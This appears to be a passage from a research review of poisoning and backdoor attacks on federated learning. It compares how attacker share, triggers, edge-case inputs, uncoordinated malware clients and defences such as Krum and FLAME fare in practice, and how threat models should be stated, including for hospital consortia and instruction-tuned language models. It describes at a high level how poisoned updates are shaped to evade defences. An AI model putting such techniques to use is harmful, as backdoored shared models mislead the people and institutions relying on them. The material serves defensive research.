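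Researchers compared federations with 3.3 percent and 0.33 percent malicious clients, which correspond to one attacker in every round and one in every ten rounds. They concluded that the attack weakens once the share falls below 1 percent. This threshold is approximate because the two shares tested differ by a factor of ten. In a federation of 10 million phones, 1 percent would be 100,000 devices.

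The backdoor was also harder to plant when the target task was more complex, as when the attacker tried to make the model misclassify sevens written by 50 people instead of 10 people. The model then had to learn more exceptions, and honest clients had more examples that contradicted them. Limiting the size of each update stopped the attack, which relied on greatly enlarged updates, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

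In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues, including Sun's co-author Kairouz, made a similar case about untargeted poisoning. They questioned whether an attacker could control as large a share of clients as researchers commonly assumed, and found that data poisoning did little damage at the shares they considered realistic. *XFED* disputes their conclusion and attributes to them the view that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems.

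### The gap between research and practice

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent criticism and begins with a survey of 14 software platforms for federated learning. All 14 offer FedAvg, and 11 list no defence against poisoning. The other three, IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower, offer Krum or similar rules. Six of the 14 are only simulators, and two of the eight meant for real deployments list a defence. A platform's feature list does not show which features its users switch on.

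Chen and colleagues describe three gaps between research and practice, the first of which concerns the attacker. Many studies assume that 20 to 50 percent of clients are malicious, that malicious clients take part on a fixed schedule, or that they can see honest clients' updates. Some attacks enlarge their updates so much that clean accuracy drops, or need so much computation that a slow device would miss the deadline for sending its update.

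Chen and colleagues calculate that, in a federation of 100 clients with ten selected at random per round, an attacker must control 71 to have a 99 percent chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. The exact number is 69, because the server does not pick the same client twice in a round, but the attacker still needs more than two thirds of the clients.

The second calculation is less convincing. It puts the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at $0.1^5$, or 0.001 percent, which is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times running. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients needs the server to select at least one of them in each round, which has a probability of about $0.67^5$, or 13 percent, over five rounds. Over hundreds of rounds, five such rounds in a row are almost certain to occur.

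The second gap is that studies often simulate federations with simple image datasets, similar data on every client, and identical devices with perfect connections. The third is that many papers report only the attack success rate in the final round. Chen and colleagues instead average the rate over the last tenth of training, and report how much it fluctuates and how clean accuracy changes.

### Which backdoors keep their effect

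Chen and colleagues compared backdoor attacks in an "ideal" and a "practical" setting. They ran six attacks on two image datasets, and four of the six on two text datasets and two tabular datasets. In each round, the server selected ten of 100 clients and combined their updates by FedAvg without a defence. The share of malicious clients ranged from 1 to 10 percent. In the ideal setting, clients had similar data (except in one image dataset, which kept its natural division by writer), equal computing power and reliable connections. In the practical setting, all three varied.

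Several attacks succeeded almost every time in the ideal setting on many of the datasets, but results in the practical setting depended much more on the attack and the data.

| Data | Result in the practical setting |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, film reviews, news articles | Several attacks still had high success rates |
| Texas100, hospital discharge records | The edge-case attack stayed effective; the other three were much weaker at every attacker share |
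| Purchase100, shopping records | A distributed trigger succeeded at one attacker share, but clean accuracy collapsed; model replacement was largely ineffective |

More malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Success rates also fluctuated widely between rounds on four of the six datasets, so a high rate in the final round could be due to chance.

The Texas100 experiment most closely resembles a medical federation. Its model sorts discharge records into 100 categories, using features such as diagnoses, age and length of stay. The edge-case attack, which mislabels rare inputs, worked consistently without greatly reducing clean accuracy. The paper does not specify the trigger, target class or share of poisoned examples for each attack, so it is unclear how rare the inputs were.

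Chen and colleagues conclude that idealized tests substantially overestimate the risk. They attribute the difference partly to random selection and small shares of malicious clients, but their configurations for the two settings differ only in data, devices and connections. If malicious clients were selected at random in both, as the description suggests, the comparison measures the effect of differences between clients, not of a weaker attacker. The failure of model replacement is also hard to interpret, because the attack works by enlarging its updates, which the practical threat model rules out.

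The experiments are more informative about small federations than about the phone systems they were meant to study. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the server would select a given client about 200 times in 2,000 rounds on average. If a server selected 1,000 of 10 million phones per round, each phone would take part an average of 0.2 times over the same 2,000 rounds.

### Reruns under common conditions

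If papers use different attacker shares and client selection rules, their success rates are not comparable. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides a common test suite for backdoor attacks and defences. In its main experiments, 10 percent of clients were malicious and the server selected clients at random. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without an attack.

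The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The FEMNIST experiment had 3,550 clients, with 30 per round, and the CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients, with 10 per round. A3FL optimizes a patch against the global model, and IBA trains a generator that alters each image differently.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, averaging | CIFAR-10, Krum | FEMNIST, averaging | FEMNIST, Krum |
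|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 5.1% | 65.2% | 0.2% |
| Patch divided among clients | 37.8% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Edge-case inputs | 46.6% | 32.5% | 91.6% | 96.5% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 31.9% | 60.1% | 3.4% |
| IBA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later presents the whole pattern. The 2020 paper that introduced this attack reported that it worked better than a single shared trigger, but Dao and colleagues found the opposite with the same number of trigger pixels (second row). The original experiments let all the malicious clients take part together at regular intervals. When Dao and colleagues restored similar conditions, the distributed attack became stronger and lasted longer, so its reported advantage seems to come from the schedule.

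The effectiveness of Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two methods for making backdoors last, also depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset or held different data, an assumption that papers rarely discuss. With different data, the clients' updates point in less similar directions and reinforce each other less. One attacker can copy data between fake clients, but separately infected phones would normally have different data.

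Programming errors may also explain some earlier results. Dao and colleagues report that A3FL's published code lets triggered images take values between −2 and 2 instead of the valid range of 0 to 1, and that correcting this made the attack much weaker. Whether the wider range is an error depends on how the code scales images, because standardized images routinely have values outside 0 to 1. They also found that Neurotoxin's experiments used the same dataset for poisoning and testing, which can make a backdoor look more general than it is.

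Optimized triggers remained effective even after these corrections. However, IBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 was as high as 60 percent before the attacker had poisoned anything, so much of its success may be test-time transfer. No aggregation rule reliably stopped both optimized attacks, IBA and A3FL. A rule that reverses parts of the update when clients disagree blocked A3FL completely on FEMNIST, but a model trained with this rule from the start reached only 27.9 percent clean accuracy, compared with 74.8 percent under plain averaging.

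The reruns also limit the conclusions we can draw from Sun and colleagues' result on update size. Limiting update size reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 99.4 percent to zero when the attacker enlarged the updates and attacked in a single round. It reduced success only from 58.2 to 48.9 percent when the attacker used the fixed patch over many rounds without enlarging the updates. FLAME flagged 11.5 percent of the malicious updates in the same multi-round attack. FLAME's success against model replacement in the DarkFed comparison is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who sends ordinary-sized updates over many rounds.

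Attacks succeeded more often against several defences than against plain averaging, but this does not necessarily mean that the defences help the attacker, because aggregation rules also differ in how far they move the model each round. Dao and colleagues show separately that larger steps make a backdoor form and fade faster.

Their largest experiments used text from tens or hundreds of thousands of users. Model replacement succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on both text tasks and remained effective for the 200 rounds after the attack stopped. But compromising 10 percent of users would require more than 8,300 of the 83,293 Reddit accounts, or about 66,000 of the 660,120 Twitter accounts. The supposedly private data in these tests are public posts, so the experiments cannot show whether an attacker could use public text in place of private messages.

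Dao and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not have a fixed client population or a fixed share of attackers, and that they tested no medical data. Their suite lets researchers compare attacks under one set of assumptions, but it does not show that those assumptions are realistic.

### An attacker confined to its own device

*XFED* tries to remove one implausible assumption, that thousands of compromised devices coordinate during an attack. In a federation of a million phones, an attacker who compromises 20 percent has 200,000 devices to coordinate. Controlling them from a central computer risks detection, and the whole attack may stop if that computer fails. The paper instead considers malware that infects phones and then acts independently on each one.

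Each compromised client has access to its own data, its training code and the global models it receives, but not to other clients' data or updates or to information about the server's defence. This access is enough for untargeted poisoning. The client first trains honestly, then shifts the result in an opposing direction. It uses the changes between successive global models to estimate how large a shift would look normal. The compromised clients do not communicate, but they work towards the same aim because they run the same malware.

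The experiments compared XFED with six earlier attacks on six datasets, usually with 20 percent malicious clients. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on shopping records, where accuracy without an attack was 72 to 75 percent.

| Defence | 100 clients, all train each round | 10,000 clients, 1% train per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 17.5 | 40.2 |
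| Median | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| FLAME | 52.9 | 71.0 |
| FoolsGold | 56.0 | 10.6 |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 2.9 |

Attackers therefore did not need to coordinate to cause severe damage, and most defences did worse with more clients. The damage still depended on the share of clients that were malicious. Against SignGuard, which compares the signs of updates, the loss in the larger federation rose from about 22 points with 5 percent malicious clients to 73 points with 20 percent.

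XFED usually did more damage than the earlier attacks when the server had a defence, but not under the plain averaging that most platforms offer by default. On MNIST without a defence, XFED lowered the model's accuracy by 81.4 points, compared with 83.6 for PoisonedFL and 84.9 for MPAF, which both use fake clients and need no genuine data. An attacker facing an undefended server therefore gains little from infecting real devices if the server admits fake ones.

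The threat model also favors the attacker by assuming that the server sends every global model to every client. If phones receive the model only when selected, an average device in the 10,000-client experiment would get five versions in 500 rounds, and would have to estimate how much the model normally changes from those five.

*XFED* rejects the conclusion of Shejwalkar and colleagues that plain averaging protects real systems. Its main results show that plain averaging fails when a fifth of the clients are malicious, but Shejwalkar and colleagues had argued that attackers would not obtain such a share. Malware removes the need for compromised devices to coordinate, but it still has to reach all of them. Compromising enough clients is harder when they are institutions. *XFED* calls coordinated attacks on hospitals unrealistic because an attacker would have to breach several secure networks,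 but its own attack, with 20 percent of 30 institutions malicious, would require six breaches even without coordination.

### Rare inputs, long training and indirect poisoning

A low share of malicious clients does not rule out backdoors. When a backdoor uses rare inputs, honest clients have little data that contradicts the attacker's. This fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose edge-case attacks succeeded on hospital records, and of Dao and colleagues, whose edge-case attacks succeeded on FEMNIST. It also fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a narrow target task is easier to attack. But edge-case inputs do not always help the attacker, since they did worse than a fixed patch on CIFAR-10.

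Long training gives a small group of attackers more opportunities, but it also gives honest clients more time to undo their work. A simple model shows the balance. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of clients is malicious, each moves its own model by a distance $s$ in the backdoor direction when selected, and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated backdoor survives each round. With equal client weights, the average level $B$ of the backdoor follows

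$$B_{t+1} = r\,B_t + \epsilon s, \qquad \text{which approaches} \qquad \frac{\epsilon s}{1-r}$$

The number of clients per round does not affect the backdoor's final strength, because sampling more clients makes malicious updates more frequent but gives each one less weight. With 0.1 percent malicious clients, the backdoor settles at $0.1s$ if it fades by 1 percent per round, and at $s$ if it fades by 0.1 percent. A backdoor that fades ten times more slowly can therefore succeed with a tenth as many attackers, but further training does not strengthen it once it reaches its limit. Real networks do not behave this simply, and defences may remove some malicious updates.

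Backdoors fade at very different rates after an attack ends. Dao and colleagues counted how many rounds the success rate stayed above 50 percent after the attack. On FEMNIST with plain averaging, the count was 48 for the fixed patch, 198 for edge-case inputs and 299 for IBA, which was close to the end of the test. An experiment that stops soon after the attack would miss these differences.

The argument about attacker shares does not apply to indirect poisoning, because an outside data supplier controls no clients. In the instruction-tuning experiments, the attack's effect depended on how many honest clients collected the supplier's data, so a real system's exposure depends on whether its clients draw on the same sources.

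### What an evaluation should state

Readers can judge a threat model only if the evaluation describes the attacker's position, share and knowledge in enough detail to compare them with a real system. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an attacker who controls the smallest hospital in the consortium could make the model classify diseased lungs as normal. The description might read as follows, with invented figures for the training schedule and the public images.

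| What to state | Entry for the consortium |
|---|---|
| Position | Control of the training computer at one genuine hospital |
| Share | One of four clients, with 10% of the images and 10% of the weight |
| Participation | Trains in all 200 rounds and attacks in the last 50 |
| Task and classes | Knows all four labels and what they mean |
| Data | The hospital's 10,000 X-rays and 5,000 public ones from a named source |
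| Model and updates | Receives every global model but no other hospital's update |
| Honest data | All four hospitals hold normal X-rays; none of their images contains the trigger |
| Training and defences | Weighted FedAvg; no limit on updates and no clean data at the server |
| Measures | Attack success and clean accuracy at each hospital, before and after poisoning |

The attacker's share needs two figures, one for clients and one for data, because the server weights hospitals by their data. The compromised hospital has 10 percent of the influence, but would have 25 percent if the server weighted all four hospitals equally. Results for an attacker with 1 percent of the clients would be irrelevant to this consortium, since even one compromised member is a quarter of the clients. An evaluation for phones should instead give the absolute number of compromised devices, because "10 percent"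 can mean ten simulated clients or a million real phones.

An evaluation of an attacker who supplies data from outside should instead state how many X-rays the attacker publishes, how many of them each hospital collects, and whether radiologists relabel them.

A description of the threat model should also state what the defender knows. Dao and colleagues gave one version of Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. FLTrust needs trusted data, so one of the consortium's hospitals would have to release X-rays, or the server would have to use public ones, whose labels and class proportions may not match the hospitals'.

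The usual test of the trigger on a clean model requires a model trained while all four hospitals were honest. The evaluation should also report clean accuracy for each class, because the overall average could fail to show a drop in the detection of collapsed lungs.

Finally, an evaluation should report attack success over more than one round. Suppose the success rates in the last ten rounds are 90, 30, 85, 25, 80, 35, 90, 20, 75 and 90 percent. The final round gives 90 percent, but the average is 62 percent, with a standard deviation of 29 points. If the consortium fixes the release date without regard to the attack, 62 percent is the better forecast. If the attacker can influence which version the hospitals release, the 90 percent rounds matter more, and the evaluation should list that influence as one of the attacker's capabilities.
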